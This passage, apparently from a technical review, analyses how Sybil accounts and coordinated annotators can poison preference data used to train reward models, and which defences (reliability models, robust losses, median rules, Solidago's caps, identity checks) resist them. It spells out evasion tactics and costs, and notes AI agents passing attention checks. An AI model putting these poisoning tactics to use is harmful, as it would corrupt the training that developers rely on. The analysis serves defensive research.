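| Reverses honest answers | 0 | −1 | 27% |

The two formulas give the same predictions in these three cases but differ in between. A Crowd-BT annotator with a quality of 0.9 errs at least 10% of the time, even when the answer is obvious. Under the second formula, an annotator with a reliability of 0.5 picks the better item 62% of the time when the gap is 1 and 92% of the time when it is 5. This formula also allows reliabilities above 1, for people who judge more precisely than the model's standard annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes annotator-specific parameters like γ as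 a common way to model differences between annotators.

An annotator who consistently favors the worse item is useful once the developer has identified them. Suppose an annotator with a reliability of −1 casts 100 votes on pairs in which honest people pick the better item 73% of the time. The better item wins only about 27 of these votes, but the developer can reverse them and learn as much as from an honest annotator's votes. An account that always picks the worse item is even more informative, because its reversed votes are always right. Random clicks carry no information about which item is better, so the fit gives them no weight.

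Developers can use these models only if the data identifies the annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability and uses it to control how strongly each vote changes a language model. Of its two datasets, MultiPref has annotator IDs but HelpSteer2 doesn't. For HelpSteer2, the study used each annotation's position in the record as a rough substitute, which can't show which votes came from the same Sybil account.

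### The algorithm of Shejole and colleagues

Scores and reliabilities multiply each other in the model, so the training loss can have several low points, and a search may stop at the wrong one. Shejole and colleagues, who presented their method in August 2026, use the same formula as Jin and colleagues but a faster way of fitting it:

1. Set every score to 0 and every reliability to 0.8.
2. Give each vote a weight κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x), where x is the annotator's reliability times the current score gap. The weight is 0.25 when x is 0 and shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. While the weights stay fixed, a sum of squares can stand in for the logistic loss.
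3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the scores. A vote from an account with negative reliability lowers the item it chose.
4. Hold the scores fixed and update each account's reliability with the formula below.
5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 several times, then shift the scores to average zero and rescale them to a standard size. Rescale the reliabilities to compensate.
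6. Return to step 2 until the average log-likelihood improves by less than one part in a million.

The reliability update is

γ = ½Σd / (Σκd² + 1)

where d is the score of the item the account chose minus the score of the one it rejected, and the sums run over the account's votes. Suppose an account casts 20 votes on pairs with a gap of 1 and picks the higher-scored item 15 times. With κ at 0.2375, its new reliability is 5/(4.75 + 1), or 0.87. If it had picked the lower-scored item 15 times, its reliability would be −0.87. The 1 in the denominator comes from a prior, an assumption made before seeing any votes, that reliabilities are near zero. It matters most for accounts with few votes.

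Shejole and colleagues prove that each round of updates gets close to the best solution for that round, but the proof doesn't cover their experiments. The proof requires a number of votes proportional to the number of annotators times the number of items, and one of their datasets has 37 million annotator-item pairs but only 250,000 votes. The proof also assumes that all scores are within 0.1 of zero, which means the best item would beat the worst at most 55% of the time.

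### Results with and without added spammers

Outside facts provide the clean ground truth for the two real datasets. In FaceAge, annotators judge which of two people is older, and in Passage, they judge which of two texts is harder to read.

| | FaceAge | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Annotators | 4,091 | 624 |
| Votes | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Votes per annotator | 61 | 19 |
| Kendall's tau, plain Bradley-Terry | 0.575 | 0.341 |
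| Kendall's tau, Rank Centrality | 0.558 | 0.289 |
| Kendall's tau, Crowd-BT | 0.579 | 0.378 |
| Kendall's tau, Jin and colleagues | 0.579 | 0.369 |
| Kendall's tau, Shejole and colleagues | 0.580 | 0.370 |

On FaceAge, estimating reliability raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 79.0% to 79.2%. The gain was small because the people who collected the data had already removed annotators who failed on pairs with large age differences. The method of Jin and colleagues, which uses the same formula, did almost as well, as expected, but took 83 seconds instead of 7. The gains were larger on Passage, where Crowd-BT did best.

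Jin and colleagues also found a modest gain when 199 people compared the populations of 15 countries. Tau rose from 0.752 to 0.790, which means two more of the 105 pairs were in the right order.

Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers, up to 80% of the original number of annotators, or 44.4% of the new total. Each spammer cast about as many votes as an original annotator, so the spammers' share of votes was about the same. They tested spammers who chose at random, spammers who always chose the item on one side of the screen, malicious spammers who gave inverted or misleading answers, and an equal mixture of all three. Each result averages ten random sets of spammers and ten random starts.

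On FaceAge, the models in which reliability multiplies the score gap did best throughout, followed by Crowd-BT. Plain Bradley-Terry and Rank Centrality got much worse. The appendices show a similar pattern for the malicious annotators' effect on accuracy and on the Passage data, but only as curves. FactorBT, a model that corrects for screen position, also lost a lot of accuracy on Passage. It can treat an annotator as biased or unskilled, but not as someone who reverses the correct answer.

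The plain fit does poorly because, by the earlier formula for flipped votes, inverted answers at a 44.4% share shrink every margin to 11% of the size it would have with honest votes. The developer would then need about 81 times as many votes for the same precision. A model that correctly gives those accounts negative reliability can use their votes in reverse, and can have more useful data than before the attack.

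However, these spammers did not try to hide, and most annotators in the starting dataset were honest. The method depends on that honest majority.

### Why the data cannot say which side is honest

Reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves γ(sᵢ − sⱼ) unchanged, so the predictions and the likelihood stay the same. But it reverses the ranking and swaps the labels of honest annotators and opponents. The earlier proof that no method can withstand an attack when half the annotators are hostile relies on the same ambiguity. Jin and colleagues resolve it by starting every annotator with the same positive reliability, which they acknowledge assumes that most annotators are trustworthy.

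A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows how much Crowd-BT's accuracy depends on its initial trust in each annotator. A hundred annotators of varying quality cast 4,000 votes on 400 pairs drawn from 100 items. Crowd-BT started either with full trust in everyone or with trust based on each annotator's results on five pairs with known answers. The table gives the share of item pairs ranked in the right order.

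| Average quality of annotators | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from full trust | Crowd-BT, starting from five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When Crowd-BT started by fully trusting every annotator, it moved the ranking further in the direction the plain Bradley-Terry fit already favored, whether correct or reversed. It raised the share of correctly ordered pairs in one ranking from 54% to 85%, but made a mostly reversed ranking slightly worse. Five comparisons with known answers were enough to choose the correct direction.

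The estimated ranking can also be reversed when most annotators are honest but have cast few votes. In one simulation by Jin and colleagues, the average tau was 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.05 when no annotators opposed the truth. When three of the nine annotators did, with the same settings, the average over 100 runs was 0.71 and the standard deviation 0.38. Those are almost exactly the figures that would result if about six of the 100 runs had reversed the ranking.

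Shejole and colleagues report that their method performs identically whether it starts with a positive reliability value or the negative of that value. Because the formula is symmetric, the two starts should produce opposite rankings. Equal performance therefore suggests that the evaluation included another step to choose between the rankings, such as assuming that the average annotator is honest.

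Estimating reliability greatly reduces the harm from always-oppose accounts when the plain Bradley-Terry ranking is still correct, but increases it when they have reversed that ranking. The ranking can reverse even when most accounts are honest, as it did at a 35% Sybil share in the earlier example with four items. A reliability model that starts from equal trust would begin with this reversed ranking and give honest accounts negative reliabilities because their votes contradict it. At a 30% share, where the plain fit still had the right order by a tiny margin, the same model would identify the Sybil accounts and restore the full gaps between items.

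### Accounts with a handful of votes

Estimating an annotator's reliability requires enough votes to distinguish dishonest voting from chance errors. If honest annotators pick the better item 73% of the time, about one in eight of those who cast only five votes will pick the worse item at least three times. The model would give these annotators negative reliabilities.

The extreme case is an account with one vote. On a pair whose scores differ by 1, the update formula of Shejole and colleagues gives the account a reliability of about 0.4 if it agreed with the current scores and −0.4 if it disagreed. The next round reverses a vote with negative reliability, so the vote supports the model's existing scores either way. The direction of the vote matters only in the first fit, when every account has a reliability of 0.8.

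Estimating annotator reliability adds little protection beyond the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit when an operator spreads false votes over many one-vote accounts. If the false votes outweigh the honest ones in that fit, later rounds strengthen the result. A prior centred on a positive reliability would avoid treating these votes as evidence for the opposite preference, but it would also give every new account unearned trust.

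The experiments support part of this argument. Shejole and colleagues divided 25,000 simulated votes among 500 to 8,000 annotators, which gave each annotator between 50 votes and about three. All the methods got worse as the number of annotators grew, and Crowd-BT declined much faster than theirs. In simulations without hostile annotators, plain Bradley-Terry beat the reliability models when votes were sparse, because it had fewer parameters to estimate. Every spammer in the tests was as active as an ordinary annotator, so the tests didn't cover false votes divided among extra accounts.

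### Accounts that lie only about the target

Each account has a single reliability for all its votes, so an operator can earn trust on unimportant pairs and use it on important ones. Suppose an account casts 100 votes on pairs with a gap of 1. It votes for the worse item in the five pairs that involve the target and answers the other 95 as an honest annotator would. It then picks the better item about 69 times instead of 73, which gives it an estimated reliability of 0.82 instead of 1. With this many votes, chance moves an honest annotator's estimate by about 0.23 in either direction, so 0.82 looks normal and the false votes keep most of their weight.

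The operator can give the account's false votes more weight by judging the other 95 pairs more accurately than the crowd, perhaps with the help of a good reward model. If the account picks the better item all 95 times, its reliability in the model of Jin and colleagues rises to ln(95/5), or about 2.9. A false vote from this account then pushes the scores nearly four times as hard as the same vote from an ordinary annotator. Crowd-BT limits this advantage because quality can't exceed 1. Shejole and colleagues define reliability as at most 1, but their published update formula doesn't enforce the limit.

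Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated a similar attack on category labels instead of pairwise votes. In the simulation, 60 annotators sorted 5,000 items into three categories. The attackers all gave the same wrong label on half of the items and the correct label on the rest. As the number of attackers grew, the accuracy of the Dawid-Skene model, an older method that estimates each annotator's error rates, quickly dropped to 50%. The accuracy of majority voting declined more slowly. The attackers probably looked like the best annotators because they always agreed with one another and were perfectly accurate on half of the items.

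### A bloc with its own ranking

Like the plain fit, reliability models assume that annotators make errors independently, but the errors of Sybil accounts are not independent. A bloc can exploit this assumption with the fixed-order voting described earlier, in which every account follows the same random ranking.

Suppose honest annotators report the true order of any pair 73% of the time, while the bloc follows its own ranking without exception. Crowd-BT can explain the votes in two ways:

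| Scores follow | Average loss on honest votes | Average loss on the bloc's votes |
|---|---|---|
| The true ranking | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| The bloc's ranking | 0.69 | Close to 0 |

A loss of 0.69 means the model can only guess. The true ranking reduces the loss on each honest vote by 0.11, while the bloc's ranking reduces the loss on each of the bloc's votes by 0.69. The bloc's ranking therefore fits the whole dataset better once the bloc casts more than about 14% of the votes. Above that share, given enough votes, the model would treat the bloc as perfect annotators and the honest majority as random clickers.

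The search might still stop at the true ranking. It starts with equal reliability for every annotator, so the first scores mostly reflect the honest majority, and the bloc's estimated reliability may fall towards zero before its ranking can dominate the scores. But this protection comes from the starting point, not from the model's measure of fit. Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm works when it starts close to the truth and the votes follow their model, which a bloc's votes don't. The spammers that Shejole and colleagues added to FaceAge and Passage didn't include a bloc with its own ranking, so those results don't show how well their method would resist one.

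### Looking for accounts that agree too often

A developer can also look for coordination by comparing accounts' votes. If each honest annotator has a 73% chance of picking the better item, two of them agree on about 61% of item pairs, while two Sybil accounts that follow the same instructions agree on all of them. The chance that two honest annotators agree on all 20 pairs they share is about 1 in 22,000. But 1,000 accounts form almost 500,000 combinations of two, so if all the accounts were honest and labeled the same 20 pairs, about 22 combinations would agree on every pair by chance.

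Traganitis and Giannakis detect coordinated accounts using the agreement rates between all pairs of annotators. When honest annotators make independent errors, these rates depend only on each annotator's own error rates. Coordinated accounts break this pattern, so the method can divide annotators into two groups. To identify the honest group, the developer must either assume that most annotators are honest or already trust one of them. The method then combines the suspicious group's answers and counts them as a single annotator, which keeps any useful information in them.

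The method did well in most tests, including some that added simulated attackers to real datasets. With one trusted annotator, it often worked even when attackers outnumbered honest annotators. But it missed attackers who falsified only a small part of the data and imitated ordinary annotators on the rest. In that test, 30% of annotators were attackers, and the method put everyone in one group.

An operator can also disguise the agreement between Sybil accounts by having each one answer at random on a different 20% of its pairs. Two such accounts agree about 82% of the time, or on about 16 of 20 shared pairs. About 6% of pairings of honest accounts agree at least that often.

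Accounts often have too few pairs in common for any such test. Suppose 1,000 accounts each cast 30 votes, with three randomly assigned accounts on each pair. Two accounts would share only 0.06 pairs on average. In the usual reward-model dataset, which has one vote per pair, they would share none. The developer would have to assign the same pairs to many accounts or compare accounts by the response features they favour.

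### The risk to honest minorities

Honest annotators who share a minority view also agree with one another and disagree with the majority. Suppose such a group has the opposite preference to everyone else on a third of pairs. If the score gap is 1 on every pair, its members agree with the common scores 58% of the time, so their reliability falls to 0.31. Their votes then count for less even on the other two thirds, where they share the majority's view. If they held the opposite preference on every pair, their reliability would be −1, and the model would count their sincere votes in favour of the answers they rejected.

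*NUTMEG* (2025) warns that standard models can rate good annotators as poor when they disagree systematically. It presents a model meant to separate such disagreement from spam. In simulations, the model's accuracy for the minority group fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose from 0% to 25%. Some items also had too few minority annotators for the model to distinguish disagreement from spam. Sybil accounts pose a harder problem, because an operator can make them disagree as systematically as a real community.

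*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for filtering spam out of subjective labels. Many recognised spammers about equally well, but some were much more likely to remove honest people who disagreed. Real spammers were often less random than other annotators, so filters that looked for unusual answers tended to remove the wrong people. With most methods, removing more annotators reduced the range of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. The filters worked best when they removed very few people.

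Investigating clusters of similar accounts is less likely to harm minorities than removing the clusters automatically. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, describes a defence that groups similar workers and then gives the groups test questions with known answers. This can expose accounts that copy careless answers from one another, but it is less useful for questions of taste or values.

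Developers have handled this risk differently. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI researchers in 2022 selected annotators partly by agreement, while Anthropic researchers did not. The Anthropic researchers chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. Their approach keeps more minority opinions in the data, but it would also admit a skilled operator whose accounts all vote the same way.

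## Limiting each account's pull and the number of accounts

A careful attacker can make every Sybil account look like a good annotator, so developers also need defences that work without identifying the fake accounts. Some of these defences assume that a certain number of votes are wrong and change how the reward model learns. Others limit how far one account can move the scores or make accounts hard to get.

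### Losses that expect wrong labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each vote with the same probability ε, which is below one half and which the developer knows. Their loss for a vote is

[(1 − ε) × loss of the recorded vote − ε × loss of the reversed vote] / (1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss on clean votes when averaged over the random reversals. For a single pair, it has the same effect as the earlier correction for flipped votes. The correction reduces precision, because the proven limit on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), making it 2.5 times as large at ε = 0.3 as at ε = 0.

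Random reversals pull every win rate towards 50%, so this loss compensates by pushing win rates away from 50%. That increases the error when a coordinated group has tipped an evenly split question. In the earlier running-shoe example, 20 Sybil votes turned an even split on the brand into a lead of 40 to 20. If the developer sets ε to the Sybil share of 1.9%, the brand's weight rises from 0.69 to 0.72, because the loss corrects the false lead as if it were a real preference that noise had shrunk.

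*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) allows for deliberate errors but assumes they are rare. The method adds a separate adjustment to the score gap for each vote and penalises large adjustments. A vote that contradicts the model gets a large adjustment, which accounts for the vote so the scores move less. In effect, this caps each vote's influence on the scores at a fixed limit, λ.

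After the attack in the brand example, the honest votes against the brand are the ones that contradict the model. Each pushes the weight with a force of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for a vote in the brand's favour. Setting λ to 0.6 therefore weakens only the honest votes on this question, and the brand's weight rises from 0.69 to 0.85. The weight on detail also rises, from 0.99 to 1.25, so the brand's importance relative to detail stays about the same.

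Bukharin and colleagues' guarantee includes an error term proportional to the fraction of wrong labels. More data removes this error only if that fraction keeps shrinking, which it doesn't if Sybil accounts keep casting 10% of the votes. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that every adjustment is zero. It therefore shows that a few wrong labels do little harm to an ordinary fit with bounded scores, but it doesn't show that the adjustments help.

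A third approach, in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), leaves out a fraction ε of the votes and searches for the scores and remaining votes that fit each other best. If the developer leaves out 20 votes in the brand example, the best fit comes from dropping all 20 honest votes against the brand, because the 40 remaining votes on the brand all favor it and the model can fit them with almost no loss. The method is meant for data that covers all the features well, but only 60 of these 1,060 votes test the brand.

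### Errors that follow a pattern

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of a reversed label separately for each pair, instead of assuming that all pairs are equally prone to error. They base the estimate on the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. A vote with an estimated 50% chance of being reversed has no effect on training. Above 50%, training favours the answer the voter rejected.

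Tests of the method used a one-billion-parameter model and UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The table shows how often the trained models' outputs matched unaltered test labels.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Chowdhury and colleagues' loss | Xu and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At 40%, the correction for random reversals did worse than no correction, because these reversals weren't random. Xu and colleagues used a formula to choose which labels to reverse, and it was based on the same kinds of features their method uses. They made the test harder by giving the method only the length features, but it could still learn the pattern in the errors.

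Coordinated votes for a brand follow a different kind of pattern. The method's features stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so it can learn that votes on long answers are unreliable, but not that votes in favour of the brand are. It also uses the model's early predictions to recognise errors. The proof that the error estimates converge assumes that those predictions are already correct, but a successful attack makes them wrong.

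Which pairs are mislabeled matters as much as how many. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, choosing the pairs that were either easiest or hardest for a clean model. Reversing the easy pairs changed how the smaller of two reward models ranked 23% of test pairs. Reversing the hard pairs changed 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. A loss that tolerates 30% random errors may therefore fail against an attacker who targets hard pairs.

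### Repairing a table of win rates

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) tries to repair the votes before training. If annotators have compared every pair of items many times, the developer can convert each win rate into a score gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one list of scores determines all the gaps, so the table of gaps has a regular structure. Robust principal component analysis splits the observed table into a regular part and a small number of exceptions. The developer discards the exceptions and ranks the items from the rest.

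The guarantee for Bradley-Terry data holds only if each item has at most n/(1024μ²) corrupted pairs, where n is the number of items and μ is at least 1 and grows if a few items dominate the structure. Even in the best case, when μ = 1, a table of 1,000 items can't have any corrupted pairs, and a table of 10,000 can have at most nine per item. An attacker who promotes one item in the larger table may corrupt all 9,999 of its pairs, and the guarantee would not cover that attack.

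The attack can also leave no exceptions to find. If false votes raise the target's score gap over every rival by one point, the table stays perfectly regular and gives the target a higher score. Nguyen and colleagues' main simulation instead corrupted randomly chosen pairs among 500 items, shifting their gaps by 5 to 10 points in random directions, enough to turn an even split into a win rate above 99% or below 1%. Their method recovered the ranking better than an ordinary fit, Rank Centrality or the Borda count, but scattered errors of that size are the easiest kind to notice.

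### Using the median annotator

In an ordinary fit, annotators can gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about humour. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. If the developer adds up their honest preferences, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, the two opinions on humour cancel out, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

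*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that an existing method isn't strategyproof, meaning an annotator can gain by misreporting. It also proves that one strategic annotator can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. But with k annotators, a fully strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, because in the worst case it must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options.

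Their compromise is approximately strategyproof. The developer fits a separate linear reward function to each annotator's votes and calculates its margin of error. For each feature, the developer then takes the median of the annotators' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, the policy maximises the lowest reward that the margins of error allow.

Suppose nine honest annotators give the brand weights from −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, and a tenth account gives it a weight of 100. The average rises from 0 to 10, but the median rises only to 0.05. Increasing the tenth weight further would not change the median.

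The guarantee limits how much any one annotator can gain by misreporting, and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of votes per annotator. It assumes that policies can adjust each feature independently, which may not hold for real text because it is hard to make an answer more detailed without also making it longer.

Using the median also reduces accuracy, even when every annotator is honest. One term in the error bound reflects the difference between the median and the average opinion, and halving it takes about four times as many annotators. Another term is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of votes each one casts. If k doubles, n must quadruple to keep this term constant, which raises the total number of votes eightfold. These are upper limits, so the actual loss may be smaller. Still, the usual dataset has far too few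 votes per annotator to fit a separate reward function for each annotator.

The guarantee covers one annotator who changes one set of votes, but not a person with several accounts. If the operator in the example adds eight accounts, each with a weight of 100, the median rises to 0.4, the most extreme honest opinion, and with ten accounts it rises to 100.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a similar failure in a system where hospitals send updates to train a shared model. One defence capped each update at the median size. It failed when 15 of the 25 participants were Sybils, because the median was then a size the Sybils had chosen. The model's score for telling positive cases from negative ones fell to 0.435, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

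### A cap on each account in Solidago

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a scoring system designed to resist Sybil attacks. It computes the scores for Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. By 2024, over 10,000 users had compared more than 35,000 videos.

Solidago fits scores to each user's comparisons separately, converts the scores to a common scale and combines them with a rule similar to a median. Each user has a voting right between 0 and 1 on each video. Hoang and colleagues prove that a user with a full voting right can move a video's combined score by at most 0.1, however extreme the user's opinion.

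The site displays scores from −100 to 100. If every account had a full voting right, an operator could raise a video's score from 0 by up to the following amounts.

| Sybil accounts | Largest shift in the combined score | Highest displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 71 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.5 |

A cap on each account's influence protects the scores only if accounts are hard to get, because an operator can otherwise get past any cap by opening more of them.

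Solidago deals with this by capping the voting rights that untrusted accounts share on each video. Beyond any trust they have earned, these accounts get at most 2 voting rights plus 10% of the trusted users' total. If trusted users have 50 voting rights on a video, untrusted accounts share at most 7 and together can move its score by no more than 0.7. The cap is the same whether an operator has ten untrusted accounts or 10,000. On a video that no trusted user has compared, untrusted accounts can still raise the displayed score from 0 to about 20.

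Users become trusted by confirming an email address from an organisation that restricts who gets one, such as the World Health Organization. An address from the free provider Proton wouldn't qualify. Other users can earn partial trust if trusted users vouch for them. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives that person a trust score of 0.13, while one who vouches for 100 people gives each of them less than 0.01.

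Unlike the vouching that Douceur analysed, Hoang and colleagues' version has a proven limit. One account's vouches, including their indirect effects, can together add at most four times its own trust to the system. If an operator took over one fully trusted account and used it to vouch for thousands of fake ones, the fake accounts together would have no more trust than four genuine users.

The limit doesn't apply to an operator who buys more trusted email addresses. Ten addresses would bring ten full voting rights, and vouching could add up to 40 more. Hoang and colleagues didn't simulate this case because they assumed that every user with a trusted address was honest. In their simulations, a looser cap gave more accurate scores than a tighter one when most users were trustworthy.

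Solidago produces a table of scores for videos that users have compared. To use the same rules in a neural reward model, developers would need a separate model for each annotator, and each model would also have to score new texts. Hoang and colleagues leave that to future research.

### Copied answers and copied voters

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) addresses a different kind of duplication, in which a dataset may contain many nearly identical answers, each of which affects the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. In one experiment, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and also played annotators with different tastes. The fitted reward was at first highest for descriptions focused on romance. After the researchers added near-copies of some answers, it was highest for those about art.

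Their solution weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Suppose three answers are at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near-copy of the third, the original and the copy get weights of 0.025 and 0.395, which total 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. The method multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of both answers. In the Paris experiment, this kept the rewards roughly the same after the researchers added the copies.

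The method can't detect duplicated voters because it receives no information about who voted. Suppose 60 honest votes split evenly between answers A and B, and an operator adds 40 votes for A, giving it 70% of the total. The weights of A and B scale the loss from every vote on this pair by the same factor, so the votes still imply a score gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85. The theory assumes the developer draws annotators at random from the population whose preferences matter. If one person owns 40% of the accounts, the method treats that person's opinion as the view of 40% of the population.

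Giving less weight to people who vote alike would not be a good substitute. Unlike a near-copy of an answer, which adds little information, a second person's independent verdict adds a good deal even when it matches the first. A rule that penalised similarity would count 1,000 honest people who agree as little more than one person, when their agreement should make the developer more confident.

The hospital study tested a defence of this kind, called FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other. When the Sybils sent identical updates, FoolsGold gave them no weight and kept the model's score at 0.888, even when 60% of participants were Sybils. The defence failed when each Sybil added its own random noise, because the Sybils' updates then resembled each other less than those of the honest hospitals, which were all learning from the same medical patterns.

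### What the accounts cost

If a cap per account works only when accounts are scarce, its strength depends on their price. Without the costs per action and for preparation, the earlier formula for attacks on chatbot rankings becomes

cost = ⌈votes needed / votes per account⌉ × price per account

Suppose a dataset will contain 30,000 votes, and an operator wants to cast 10% of them. There is no reliable market price for accounts, so the table uses $100 each, the price in AlgorithmWatch's failed purchase, and also shows the cost if accounts were much cheaper.

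| Votes allowed per account | Sybil accounts needed | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $5 each | All accounts needed for 30,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | $300 | $15 | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | $3,000 | $150 | 300 |
| 20 | 150 | $15,000 | $750 | 1,500 |

A strict vote limit makes the attack 50 times as expensive as a loose one does. But even at $15,000, the attack costs little compared with the roughly $500,000 that Lambert estimates for a typical annotation contract, and a company that wants to promote its product could easily afford it. On a paid platform, the operator also earns wages. At an assumed $1 per vote, 3,000 votes would pay for 30 accounts at $100 each.

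Vote limits also require the developer to recruit and train 1,500 annotators instead of 30, and they give reliability models less evidence about each account.

An attack on one feature may need so few votes that a vote limit hardly matters unless pairs are also assigned at random. In the brand example, an operator who can choose pairs needs 20 votes, which one account could cast even under the strictest limit in the table. With random assignment, the operator would have to cast about 520 votes for 20 of them to fall on the 40 pairs, out of 1,040, that test the brand. At 20 votes per account, that takes 26 accounts instead of one.

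Identity checks make accounts more expensive to obtain because each one requires a different person's identity documents. The hospital study similarly proposes admitting only participants with a verified identity. This suits hospitals, which are few and easy to look up. For crowdworkers, the check confirms who opened an account but not who is using it, and the trade in rented annotation accounts depends on that gap. Repeated checks, such as live video calls at random times, would make renting harder because the owner would have to stay available.

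### AI agents as annotators

Besides paying for accounts, an attacker needs someone to cast the votes. If each comparison takes three minutes, 3,000 votes take 150 hours. An AI agent that can use a website removes most of that labour and lets one person run many accounts at once.

Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, were designed to catch people who aren't reading. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites CloudResearch, a company that recruits research participants, as finding that modern agents pass these checks as well as typical participants do. Agents that are cheap and open make the problem harder to control, as *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns. A provider can suspend a customer who misuses its agent, but it has no such control over someone who runs an open one on their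 own computer.

Fully automated participants seem to be uncommon so far, making up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Workers more commonly consult a chatbot, though published estimates range from 0% to 35%. Most earlier estimates relied on workers' own reports or on error-prone detection tools. The new study surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and compared the submission records of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with their donated chat histories. It found that AI-assisted submissions were rare and highly concentrated, but researchers routinely approved them.

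Those 408 people had volunteered their chat histories, which someone running fake accounts would be unlikely to do, so the study is better evidence about ordinary workers than about attackers. The approvals are more worrying for developers, because they suggest that normal quality control wouldn't stop an operator who used AI to do the work.

Even when no operator controls the accounts, AI assistance can make annotators vote alike. If 100 workers all ask the same chatbot which answer is better, the developer pays for 100 votes but gets little more information than one vote would provide.

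### Test questions and patterns of support

Developers can mix in questions with known answers and remove accounts that fail them. This works against accounts that click at random or choose the wrong answer on every pair, but not against accounts that lie only about one target.

Test questions about matters of taste can also remove honest annotators. Suppose a developer tests annotators on ten HH-RLHF labels, which Wu's participants matched only 56.1% of the time, and requires seven matches. If every question is equally hard, only about 29% of honest annotators would pass, compared with 17% of people who click at random. An operator who recognised the questions from the public dataset could pass every time. Developers should therefore use test questions whose answers careful people rarely dispute, and should keep the questions secret.

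Random assignment provides another check because the developer can predict how often honest participants should favour any given source. *Fortytwo* (2025) applies this idea to a network of AI models that answer questions and rank one another's answers. With 20 participants of equal quality, each should rank any other in the top half about 53% of the time. If a participant ranks another in the top half more than a fifth more often than this, the system reduces the weight of that support. Under the mildest of the typical penalties, a participant that ranks another in the top half every time has its support for that participant cut to 2.5% of its original weight.

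An operator can avoid the penalty by having the accounts support each other just under 63% of the time. The rule can also penalize honest participants, who should often rank an unusually good model in the top half. A developer who adapted the rule to preference votes would have to compare each account's support for a chatbot or brand with the support from other accounts, instead of with a fixed rate. The adapted rule would work only while most of those other accounts were honest.

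### The burden on honest participants

Every limit on accounts also affects honest people. A passport check excludes people without a valid passport, a list of trusted email domains favours employees of established institutions, and vouching favours people who already know a member. If the people favoured by these checks have different preferences from everyone else, the dataset will have fewer fake voters but a less representative set of real ones.

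Solidago's shared limit for untrusted accounts protects the scores, but it lets fake accounts dilute honest newcomers' votes. If ten honest newcomers share 7 voting rights on a video, each has 0.7. If an operator adds 990 accounts, each newcomer has only 0.007. The operator's accounts can't move the score beyond the limit, but they hold 99% of the voting rights reserved for untrusted accounts.

Identity checks also create a record that links names to opinions. Hoang and colleagues note that people may face retaliation for supporting content that criticises a government, an employer or a colleague. Solidago lets users keep their comparisons private but gives private ones half the normal weight because outsiders can't audit them, so people with the most reason to hide their votes have less influence.

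An annotation company can reduce this risk by checking each person's identity documents itself and giving the developer only a random code for each account. The developer could then limit each account's votes, assign pairs at random and compare accounts without learning anyone's name. The company would still have to prevent one person from obtaining several codes, and annotators would have to trust it not to reveal which code was theirs.
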